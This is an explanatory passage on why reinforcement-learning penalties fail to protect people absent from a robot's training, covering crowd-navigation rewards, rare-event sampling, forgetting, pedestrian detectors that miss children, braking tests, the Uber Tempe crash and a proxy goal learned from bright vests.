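We can infer little from Hao's numbers about how much space a robot should leave around people, because the obstacles were pillars, which don't move. A child running at 2 metres per second covers the arm's 48 mm margin in about a fortieth of a second, and half a metre in a quarter of a second. The layout was also fixed, so the policy could memorise where not to go. Hao points out that a policy that cannot observe obstacles has no basis for avoiding them if their positions change each time. This was one simulated task, and only contact with the hand counted as a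 collision.

The closest human counterpart to a thicker pillar is someone who takes up more space than the people in training, such as a wheelchair user or a parent with a pram. A robot that learned to leave a wide gap around warehouse workers has some margin for error around these people, provided it responds to them as it did to the workers.

### Distance rules around people

Robots designed for crowds are commonly trained with both kinds of penalty. All the work covered by the survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) penalises both collisions and coming uncomfortably close. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) gives typical values: +1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and a mild penalty for coming within 20 cm of a person. In other designs, the penalty rises more steeply near contact. The penalty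 in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) is roughly inversely proportional to the distance, and the paper notes that this provides no formal guarantee of safety.

Some designers take the distances from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who described zones of personal space around people. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) penalised a simulated robot for moving deeper into these zones and rewarded it for moving out. They tested two policy designs in a crowded corridor. Adding this term reduced the first design's collisions from 38% of episodes to 20%, and its average closest approach to a person on successful trips grew from 19 cm to 71 cm. The second design also kept much further away, but its collisions fell only from 27%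 to 23%, so a policy that leaves more space on successful trips can still collide often on others.

Two studies tested distance penalties under conditions absent from training. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained robots among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a 3-by-3-metre arena and tested them with up to 21. Their personal-space penalty is potential-based, so it should mainly help the robot learn. Within the training range, it made almost no difference. With 21 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 79.6% of episodes with a collision penalty alone and 80.4% with the personal-space penalty added. The rate rose to 86.4% when the personal-space penalty also shrank as the space around the robot became more crowded, which stopped it from overwhelming the reward for reaching the goal.

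The benefit appeared only outside the training range, as in Hao's experiment, but it was much smaller. How the robot observed the crowd mattered far more. The policy received a list with a fixed number of places for nearby pedestrians, and the successful version capped how many could be filled. When Zhang and colleagues removed that cap, larger crowds filled places that had always been empty in training, and the success rate with 21 pedestrians fell to 2%, even with the full personal-space penalty.

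The other study, *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (Pohland, Tan and colleagues, 2024), changed how people moved. It first varied the distance at which the penalty begins. With no such distance, the robot often hit people, and with more than 10 cm, it often ran out of time. A distance of 10 cm worked well when the pedestrians were fairly predictable, but not when their movements became more random.

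Pohland and colleagues then made the penalty distance depend on the person. Their robot uses a person's recent speed and acceleration to estimate how far that person departs from the usual walking model, on a scale from 0 to 1. In training, the penalty begins at 20 cm for a fully predictable person and at 70 cm for someone halfway up the scale. They tested the robot in 100 scenarios with a mix of pedestrians, many of whom followed walking models absent from its training. The original policy had 153 collisions. Training among erratic pedestrians reduced this to 39, but adding the estimate of unpredictability raised it to 84. Adding the adjustable distance as well reduced it to 28.

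Most of the reduction therefore came from meeting erratic people in training. The estimate helped only once the reward gave the robot a reason to act on it. Similarly, Hao's arms gained nothing visible from observing the pillars. An adjustable distance works better with strangers than a fixed one, because it responds to how a person moves and needs no list of types of people. But the robot has to see some odd movement first, and Pohland and colleagues note that keeping a greater distance is less effective in tight spaces.

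Designers can also set a different penalty distance for each kind of person. In *Enhancing Navigational Safety in Crowded Environments using Semantic-Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Navigation*, Kästner, Li and colleagues (2021) gave simulated adults a zone of 1 metre, children 1.2 metres and older people 1.5 metres. The robot without zones collided in 26.25% of episodes. With zones, the rate fell to 8.25%, or 6.25% when the zones also grew with the person's speed, but paths were 10% and 19% longer respectively. The robots with zones also received each person's exact position and type, while the robot without them had only a laser scan, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement. Children were present in training, the simulator labelled all of them correctly, and they walked at 0.4 metres per second, more slowly than the adults.

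## Why the learner must meet the harm during training

Kästner and colleagues could penalise a robot for coming within 1.2 metres of a child because their simulator contained children. The delivery robot's warehouse contains none, and changing the size or shape of the penalty does not make up for their absence.

Let θ stand for the network's weights, R(θ) for the average return from the task, and p(θ) for the probability that the robot hits a child in a training episode. If the program subtracts C for such an episode, training tries to raise

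J(θ) = R(θ) − C p(θ).

Learning algorithms do this by estimating the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest:

∇J(θ) = ∇R(θ) − C ∇p(θ).

No policy can hit a child in a simulator without children, so the probability of hitting one, p(θ), is zero for every choice of weights. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and multiplying that by the penalty C gives zero whether C is 100 or 10 million. Two training runs with these different values of C, but the same starting weights and random numbers, would produce the same robot because the line of code that subtracts C never runs. A penalty for getting close to children would have no effect either, since the robot never comes near one.

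The robot hits workers early in training, so the penalty for hitting them changes its weights. How it behaves around a child, whom it never met in training, depends on how those changes generalize.

### One episode in a million

Suppose the simulator does produce a child, but only in one episode in a million, and training runs for 100,000 episodes. The chance that the robot never meets a child is

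(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

Nine out of ten training runs of 100,000 episodes would therefore contain no child. A 95% chance of meeting at least one child would require about 3 million episodes. The robot is penalized only if it hits the child. If an untrained robot hits a child in one meeting out of ten, about 99% of the 100,000-episode runs would contain no hit.

In those runs p(θ) is above zero, but the algorithm has no way to find out. An algorithm that adjusts the policy directly can estimate the gradient of p from n episodes as

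∇p(θ) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ ∇ log P_θ(τᵢ),

where hᵢ is 1 if episode i includes a hit and 0 otherwise, and P_θ(τᵢ) is the probability of that episode under the current weights. Every episode without a hit adds zero to the sum, so the estimate is exactly zero until the first hit.

After the first hit, the gradient estimate is very noisy. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) compares an estimate that uses all the data with one that keeps only the contributions of safety-critical events. It assumes that ordinary events contribute nothing on average and that the size of a contribution doesn't depend on whether the event is critical. Under these assumptions, if one sample in n is critical, the first estimate has at least n times the variance of the second, so for one in a million the factor is at least a million. The assumptions are idealised, and Liu and Feng expect the second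 assumption to hold best at the start of training.

They also point out that the problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from. In the data used to train driving systems to recognise objects, common cases often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one. Standard methods for rebalancing data usually handle imbalances of less than a thousand to one.

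### What similar experience can supply

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge, learning purely by trial and error, will avoid a catastrophic action only if it has tried that action or a similar one. Whether it avoids a catastrophic action it has never tried therefore depends on what counts as similar.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give one precise version. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a there. They assume that for any two situations x and x′,

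|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. They call this local generalisation. If the mentor stopped for an adult three metres ahead, and a child three metres ahead is a nearby situation, then stopping is almost as safe as whatever the mentor would have done for the child.

The bound loosens as the distance grows. A worker walking along a marked aisle provides some information about a child walking along a pavement, but much less about a child who runs out between parked cars, where a speed that was safe in the aisle may leave too little time to stop. The assumption also requires only that the bound hold under some way of describing situations, which may not be the way a trained network represents them. A network might represent a small child as more similar to a low trolley than to an adult in a vest.

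Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, in the worst case an agent must either keep asking the mentor or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm whose extra risk and rate of asking both shrink towards zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn. But an agent that can learn only by trying actions has no basis for predicting what an untried action will do, and Plaut and colleagues call its problem hopeless. The delivery robot is in this position because nobody in the warehouse simulator can tell it what to do about a child.

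### Penalties that agents forget

Saunders and colleagues tested whether an agent that does cause the harm in training stops after enough penalties, when the penalty is larger than anything it could gain by causing the harm. They used three Atari video games and chose one event in each to count as a catastrophe. In *Pong*, a simple table-tennis game, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In *Road Runner*, it was dying on the first level.

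Their own method used a human overseer, and later a program trained to imitate the human, to block catastrophic actions. For comparison, they trained agents that had an overseer only at the beginning and afterwards received penalties without being stopped. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than the best score any agent achieved in a whole game. In the third game, *Space Invaders*, reward clipping kept the penalty from being that large. The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with neither penalties nor an overseer, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

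To find out why, the researchers counted the catastrophes attempted by the *Pong* agent that the overseer program was still blocking. This agent received a penalty for each attempt. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it always took its policy's most probable action or picked actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode.

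| How the agent picked actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning still on, the rate was higher without random choice than with it, which suggests that random choice was not the main cause. Switching learning off lowered the rate both with and without random choice. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting, sometimes down to one in a billion and sometimes up to 0.3.

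This is *catastrophic forgetting*, a network's loss of something it learned earlier because recent training no longer includes it. The network uses the same weights for every situation. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, it trains only on the rest of the screen, and some updates meant to improve its play there also change what it would do near the bottom. Avoiding the harm has removed the hits from its training data, so C can't correct these changes until the agent goes back and another hit occurs.

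A robot with fixed weights can't forget what it learned once it is on the street. But if its behaviour drifts during training, as the *Pong* agent's did, the engineers might copy the weights when its behaviour has worsened. They may also retrain the robot later for a new site, and it could forget then.

Newer algorithms than the one in the toy *Pong* example also forget. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) taught simulated cars to park in four kinds of space, one after another, with 500,000 training steps for each. Two of the three algorithms lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after training moved on to spaces at a 25-degree angle. The third, SAC, learns from a buffer of its last million steps. It kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, when newer experience was replacing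 the perpendicular parking in the buffer.

Mixing the four kinds of space throughout training largely solved the problem, and each algorithm did about as well as when it learned each kind separately. Nolle and colleagues note that this works only if the designer knows in advance which tasks will matter. They also tried penalising changes to weights that had been important for earlier tasks. With one of the algorithms prone to forgetting, this reduced the average loss of performance on those tasks only from 0.90 to 0.76 at best. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) also reports forgetting in language models trained by reinforcement learning, and finds that replaying earlier material reduces it.

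Agents can avoid forgetting, though. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a card game whose developers keep changing the rules. They made each learning step much smaller than usual. After the agent had adapted to one update, they returned it to the old version of the game, and it played as well as an agent that had never left that version.

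However, the agent had stopped taking one card that the update had weakened. When the researchers restored the card's old rule, the agent had 156 chances to take it and never did. With further training, it still didn't take the card for roughly another 200 million decisions. Its preference for the card recovered only because the game sometimes put a copy in its hand. Small steps preserved the behaviour the agent still practised, but the agent could not learn from them about an option it no longer tried.

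### A learned fear of danger

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) tried to keep rare disasters in the agent's memory. Their agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the return that will follow each action and learn from a buffer of recent experience. A large penalty stops working once newer experience replaces the disasters in that buffer.

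Their solution adds a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After every catastrophe, the program stores the states that came just before it in a separate danger buffer. It stores safe states in another buffer and trains the fear model on equal numbers of each, so the examples of danger never become rare. The main network then adjusts its estimate for the action it took towards

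y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and λ sets the strength of the fear. The agent now loses reward for approaching danger, even if it has not crashed for a long time.

In one test, the agent earned more the higher it climbed on a hill, but fell off if it went too far. An ordinary agent quickly learned to stay on the hill, but later began to climb all the time, wherever it was. Agents with the fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the game *Asteroids*, the fear model raised the score and reduced the number of lives lost. In *Seaquest*, it raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same, perhaps because the agent could earn more by accepting deaths.

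In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, a fear radius of five steps often failed because an agent that close to a catastrophe could no longer recover. Training more often on the stored catastrophes, without a fear model, did not help.

Lipton and colleagues prove that a perfect fear model reduces the best achievable average reward by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a danger state and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a car on an empty motorway, ε may be tiny. A delivery robot on a crowded pavement is often a few steps away from hitting someone, so the theorem is a much weaker guarantee that fear won't make it too timid to work. A more fundamental problem is that a catastrophe has to happen and be labelled as one before the fear model can learn from it. The model helps an agent remember its training accidents, but it has no examples of accidents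 involving people the agent never met in training.

Newer versions of the idea also try to respond to unfamiliar situations. Sanchez and Sahin (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, use a network with an added memory to deter agents from states that end the episode but give no informative penalty. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, compute fear from the predicted chance of a safety violation and the uncertainty of that prediction. If fear passes a threshold, an expert takes control and the agent learns from the expert's actions. The threshold falls when events differ from what the agent's model predicted.

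One of their tests placed a pedestrian behind a parked truck, a hazard the simulated car had not met before. An ordinary learner, penalised for each collision, was still crashing after extended training. The agent with the fear signal became steadily safer, but it also had an expert trained on human driving to show it the right response. Meeting the harm during training may therefore be necessary but not enough for a learner to avoid it.

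In 100 test scenarios based on recorded traffic, with other vehicles deliberately made dangerous, the fear-based agent collided in 13.2% of runs, compared with 43.8% for an ordinary SAC agent. The basic reward subtracted 1 for a crash, the same amount the car gained from one unit of forward progress, so this weak penalty may explain some of the gap. Hu and colleagues warn that the fear signal may be wrong in highly unusual situations, where a person absent from the training data would most need it to be right.

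### Making rare dangers common

The most direct remedy is to make the danger frequent in the simulator. If a child appears in one episode in 100 instead of one in a million, the 100,000 episodes contain about 1,000 encounters. A robot trained on these episodes will act as if children were much more common than they are, which may be acceptable for a delivery robot.

A designer can keep the original averages by reweighting the episodes. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* applies this method, called importance sampling, to testing. The method draws a case x with a raised probability q(x) instead of its natural probability P(x), then multiplies the result by P(x)/q(x). In the example, each episode with a child gets a weight of 1/10,000, so a penalty of 10 million counts as 1,000. The average penalty stays the same, but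 its variance is about 10,000 times smaller.

Oversampling can also draw on recorded data. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) scores moments of recorded driving by how unusual the expert's manoeuvre was, so that emergency braking counts more than driving straight. *Real-DRL* (2025) chooses which stored experiences to train on according to how close the system is to danger, because random sampling cannot guarantee enough dangerous ones. But *RCG* (2025) notes that ordinary driving records contain almost no critical events, and it uses real crash records to guide the generation of new scenarios.

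An agent can also learn from near misses. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), they are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests, and they include examples of a car recovering from a dangerous situation. Training on both crashes and near misses improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test facility.

Forcing an agent into experiences it would not choose can also work. The card-playing agent seldom picked cards that are useful only in combination. When Wang and colleagues made it take a whole family of such cards in half of its training games, it began to choose them in the other half.

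### Searching for failures

To find dangerous situations, a program can also move the other cars and pedestrians until the driving system fails, then add those scenes to training. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) points out that replaying natural traffic, training on a graded curriculum and training against adversaries use the same form of learning and differ mainly in the distribution of scenarios. Each replaces D with a distribution containing more of the events the designer cares about.

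Recent results show clear gains, especially when the search targets a particular system's weaknesses. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained two driving planners, each on scenes built around its own failures. In a test of dangerous encounters, collision rates fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for one planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the other. Training on dangerous scenes that were not aimed at either planner reduced the first one's rate to 19.1% but did not improve the second's, which was 38.8%.

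*CriticalScenes* (2026) reports a similar difference between planners. Training on its generated scenes cut one planner's collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, but another's only from 66.7% to 65.2%. The first planner became only slightly better at detecting other road users, so most of its improvement must have come from how it responded to them. These planners learn largely from example trajectories, so the results are evidence for adding dangerous scenes to training, but not for penalties themselves.

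A larger share of dangerous scenes in training is not always better. In *RiskStage* (2026), three planners had the fewest collisions when trained only on dangerous scenes, in tests where the other traffic followed a recording and could not react. In tests where the planners' actions changed what happened next, they scored best when dangerous scenes made up 25% or 50% of the training mixture.

The car must also be able to avoid the harm in the training scenes. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) found that a driving agent learned better from dangerous scenarios it could survive than from unrestricted ones. The formula for J helps explain this. If the car crashes whatever it does, p(θ) is 1 for every policy, so its gradient is zero, as it was when there were no children.

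All these methods depend on what somebody put into the simulator or the records. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes simulated edge cases as "still limited to human imagination". Crash records include accidents that nobody imagined, but only those that have already happened. Henry Liu, who directs the Michigan test facility, describes a "seesaw problem" in which training on one failure is followed by an unexpected variant of that failure or an entirely new one.

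Very broad simulated training makes it more likely that a stranger resembles someone the agent has met, and models pretrained on images and text can add knowledge of people from outside the simulator. A search for worst cases is limited to what the simulator contains. In the delivery robot's warehouse, it could find the worst moment for a worker to step out from behind a rack, the worst walking speed and the worst lighting, but it would never find a child, because the simulator has none.

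## Whether the machine recognises the person

Suppose the engineers add children to the simulated warehouse, and the delivery robot learns to stop for them every time. It may still hit a child on the street if it fails to detect the child. In training, the simulator calculates the penalty from its exact record of where people are, and many policies receive that record too, as Kästner and colleagues' robots did. On the street, the robot has only its sensors and a *detector*, a program that picks people out of the sensor data. Most detectors are neural networks that draw a box around each person in a camera image and attach a confidence score.

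A detector can miss a person, mistake the person for something else or find the person too late. If it misses a child, the policy receives the same input as it would on an empty pavement, so the robot drives on. A penalty of any size can only make the robot more cautious on every pavement that looks empty, because the policy cannot learn to treat identical inputs differently.

Engineers can simulate the detector's errors during training by deleting some people from the policy's input while still penalising the robot for hitting them. The robot may then learn to slow down where the detector could have missed someone. But how much it slows down depends on the error rate in the simulator. If the engineers measured that rate on adults, the robot will be too fast around children.

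### How much a better policy can help

Consider only encounters in which the robot would hit the person if it did not react. Let m be the share of people the detector misses and a the share of detected people the policy avoids. If the robot hits everyone the detector misses, the chance of a collision is

P(hit) = m + (1 − m)(1 − a).

Suppose, for illustration, that the policy avoids 99.9% of the people it detects, and that the detector misses 1% of adults and 5% of children. The table gives the collisions in 100,000 encounters with each group.

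| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Detector missed the person | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Detector found the person, policy failed | 99 | 95 |
| Total | 1,099 | 5,095 |

The policy treats the two groups identically, but the robot hits nearly five times as many children. If a larger penalty made the policy ten times as reliable, collisions would fall only to about 5,010 for children and 1,010 for the other group. Halving the detector's miss rate for children would prevent almost 2,500 collisions.

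This calculation counts one image per person, whereas a real camera takes many images a second. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a child in 5% of images would miss the same child in ten consecutive images only about once in 10 trillion times. But consecutive images show the same child in the same coat and the same light, so whatever caused the first miss will often cause the next.

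### Miss rates for children

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight widely studied detectors on four sets of street images from Europe and the United States. Two annotators labelled the people in the images as adults or children. The researchers included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing blocking the view, so these should have been fairly easy cases.

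On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, a difference of 20.14 percentage points. Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults in every set of images, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 comparisons. The average differences between women and men (1.19 points) and between people with light and dark skin (0.44 points) were much smaller.

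| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% |
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% |

The two detectors that missed the fewest adults missed children at about five times the rate they missed adults. CSP had the smallest gap of the eight detectors, but it missed half the children. A designer who wants to protect children should therefore compare the miss rates for children, since a small gap may only mean that the detector also misses many adults.

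Darkness raised the average miss rate from 18.80% by day to 37.72% at night for adults, and from 41.25% to 63.20% for children.

These rates don't translate directly into accident rates. A detection counted only if the detector's box matched the annotators' box closely enough, so a box around a child's head and shoulders could count as a miss even though a car might have braked for it. The detectors were also publicly available research models working from single images, while many driving systems add radar and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light.

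The test images contained only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults. Li and colleagues repeated the test with as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap in detection between adults and children remained. The imbalance in the test images therefore did not cause the gap, but the imbalance in the images used to train the detectors might have.

### Why detectors miss more children

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had found a similar pattern in older detectors. Each of the 24 best performers missed a larger share of children than of adults, on average 1.4 times as large. Brandão suggested that this may be because ordinary street photographs contain few children, who are a minority of the population and spend much of the day in school. Brandão also suggested that children may be harder to detect because they are smaller and more often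 run, sit and bend down to pick things up than adults.

Size probably explains part of the gap. Li and colleagues found that the people the detectors missed tended to occupy small areas of the image, as children do. A distant adult also looks small, but the car has more time to react.

A child 1 metre tall looks as tall in an image as a 1.75-metre adult standing 1.75 times as far away. If a detector finds people only once they reach a certain height in the image, and it first finds the adult at 35 metres, it will first find the child at 20 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop. It would stop well short of the adult but hit the child at about 11 km/h, even though the detector found the child and the policy braked as hard as it should.

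In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people with parallel legs, straight elbows or a side-on view. Parallel legs usually mean that someone is standing still, so this result doesn't support the idea that running makes children harder to detect. It doesn't cover bending or sitting. The side-on result is particularly concerning because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

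Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. A parked car hides the legs first and hides more of a child than of an adult.

The miss rate also depends on the minimum confidence score at which a detection counts. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of the pedestrians in this test with no minimum and 10.8% with a minimum of 0.75. For another detector, ALFNet, the miss rate rose from about 7% to 61%. But without a minimum, the robot may keep stopping for shadows and signposts. Choosing the minimum is like setting the size of a penalty, because it trades missed people against unnecessary stops and may affect children and adults differently.

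### Braking tests with dummies

Tests of automatic emergency braking cover the whole system, from sensor to brakes. These systems brake when they detect an imminent collision. They need not involve a policy trained on penalties, but they depend on detection just as such a policy does.

*Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (American Automobile Association, 2019) tested four cars by driving them at dummies at 20 mph. The cars avoided the adult dummy in 40% of runs and the child dummy in 11%. However, the child darted out from between two parked cars, according to the association's fact sheet, while the adult crossed in open view. Some of the difference must come from the obstruction and the shorter warning.

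Current official tests include child dummies, but they don't isolate the effect of size. *Front crash prevention*, the test protocol of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, uses a child dummy that runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight and an adult dummy that walks across the road in the dark. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026), a European protocol, also specifies a child-sized dummy. To measure the effect of size alone, a tester would have to send both dummies across the same road at the same speed and in the same light.

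The effect of clothing is easier to isolate, and it can be large. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers drove three 2023 cars towards an adult dummy at 25 mph at night. In some trials, the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a walking person. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow down in any of these trials. The Subaru stopped in time in all but one, in which it slowed by more than 80%.

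The Honda also did not slow in any trial in which the dummy wore a reflective jacket. Its camera captured many images of the dummy during each approach, so these failures are good evidence that more images do not reliably correct a missed detection.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, the source of these results, Kidd and Spivey (2025) suggest that the systems may have treated the strips as separate segments instead of a complete human form. They also warn that standard test dummies may encourage manufacturers to design detectors too narrowly. In the usual IIHS test, the adult and child dummies both wear a black shirt and blue trousers, so a manufacturer could do well with a detector that works poorly on people in other clothes.

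The strips were on black clothing, unlike most real safety gear. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) used a full high-visibility outfit of the kind road workers wear. At night, a Honda Accord avoided the adult dummy in two of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothes and in none when it wore the outfit. A Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in every run, with or without the outfit. The outfit helped the other two cars, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3. Small differences mean little with five runs per condition, but the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any run with the outfit.

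Detection at night has improved considerably. In 2019, none of the four models avoided the adult dummy at night, but in 2025 newer versions avoided it in 60% of runs when it wore ordinary clothes. Imperfect detection can still save lives. According to IIHS, pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, though they have a negligible effect on dark roads.

### The Tempe crash

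On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the driving software had recorded.

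The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Once fully applied, the hardest braking the software allowed could have stopped the car in about 30 metres. There was ample time to stop, but the software did not classify her consistently.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
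| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
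| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane. Without them, the software treated her as stationary or assumed that she would travel along the lane she was in, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted her path, because it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could predict such a path from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but Uber's human operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers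 during tests.

The software only detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. It had also designed the software not to brake hard when that could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

The car's failure to recognise the person was only one of several. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to switch off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it.

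The NTSB describes a system that planned its movements from predicted paths, and does not mention training with penalties. But a policy trained in a simulator, with a large penalty for hitting pedestrians, would have had the same difficulty if it relied on this software for people's positions and movements. Its input would have shown a series of parked or passing objects, none of them on a collision course until the last moment.

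Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with a newer version, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a case it had already studied, so the result is little evidence about other unusual pedestrians. Keeping the earlier positions is still a useful precaution, because a car can avoid something moving into its path without knowing what it is.

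### Why a detector cannot identify civilians

A delivery robot should avoid everyone, so its detector only has to find people. A designer of a military robot might instead penalise it for harming civilians. This is easy to program in a simulator, where every figure can be labelled as a civilian or not. In a real war there are no such labels, and a better camera cannot supply them because "civilian" is a legal status.

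Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) broadly defines civilians as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces, and protects them from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause a certain kind of harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to support one side of the conflict against the other.

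By this account, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The journeys differ in their purpose and their connection to the fighting. An image of the truck may not show this difference, because the driver, truck and cargo may look exactly the same in both cases.

Weapons and uniforms don't reliably show whom the law protects, either. A farmer who carries a rifle to protect a herd can still be a civilian. The law also forbids attacking soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, though they are not civilians. A penalty that applied only to civilians would not cover these soldiers.

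When fighters are rare, many of the people a classifier labels as fighters can be civilians, even if the classifier is very accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a town has 9,900 civilians and 100 fighters, and that a classifier correctly labels 99% of each group. It would label 99 fighters and 99 civilians as fighters, so half the people it labelled as fighters would be civilians.

The protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt about a person's status to treat that person as a civilian. A finite penalty instead allows a robot to shoot when the chance of hitting a civilian seems low enough. If it gained 1 unit for shooting a fighter and lost 99 for shooting a civilian, it would do best to shoot whenever it estimated that chance at less than 1%. The estimate might also be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. In 2021, the news site Defense One reported remarks by Major General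 Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force about an experimental program for recognising missiles, which, unlike civilians, have a characteristic shape. He said that when the program received images from a different angle, it was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence was 90%.

In 2021 the Red Cross recommended that states rule out autonomous weapons that target people. A penalty for harming any person would fit that position, and the robot would not have to judge anyone's legal status. It would still need a detector that finds people lying wounded, sheltering in doorways or carrying children, who may look very different from the pedestrians in ordinary street images.

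## When the agent learns a substitute for the rule

Even if the delivery robot's detector finds every child on the street, in any light, the robot may still drive into one, because training may have taught it to avoid bright vests rather than people. Everyone in the simulated warehouse wears a bright vest, so a robot that avoids vests does exactly as well there as one that avoids people.

Two reward functions show the ambiguity. R_person subtracts 100 when the robot touches a person, and R_vest subtracts 100 when it touches a bright vest.

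| What the robot touches | R_person | R_vest | Occurs in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A worker in a vest | −100 | −100 | Yes |
| A child without a vest | −100 | 0 | No |
| A vest on a coat hook | 0 | −100 | No |

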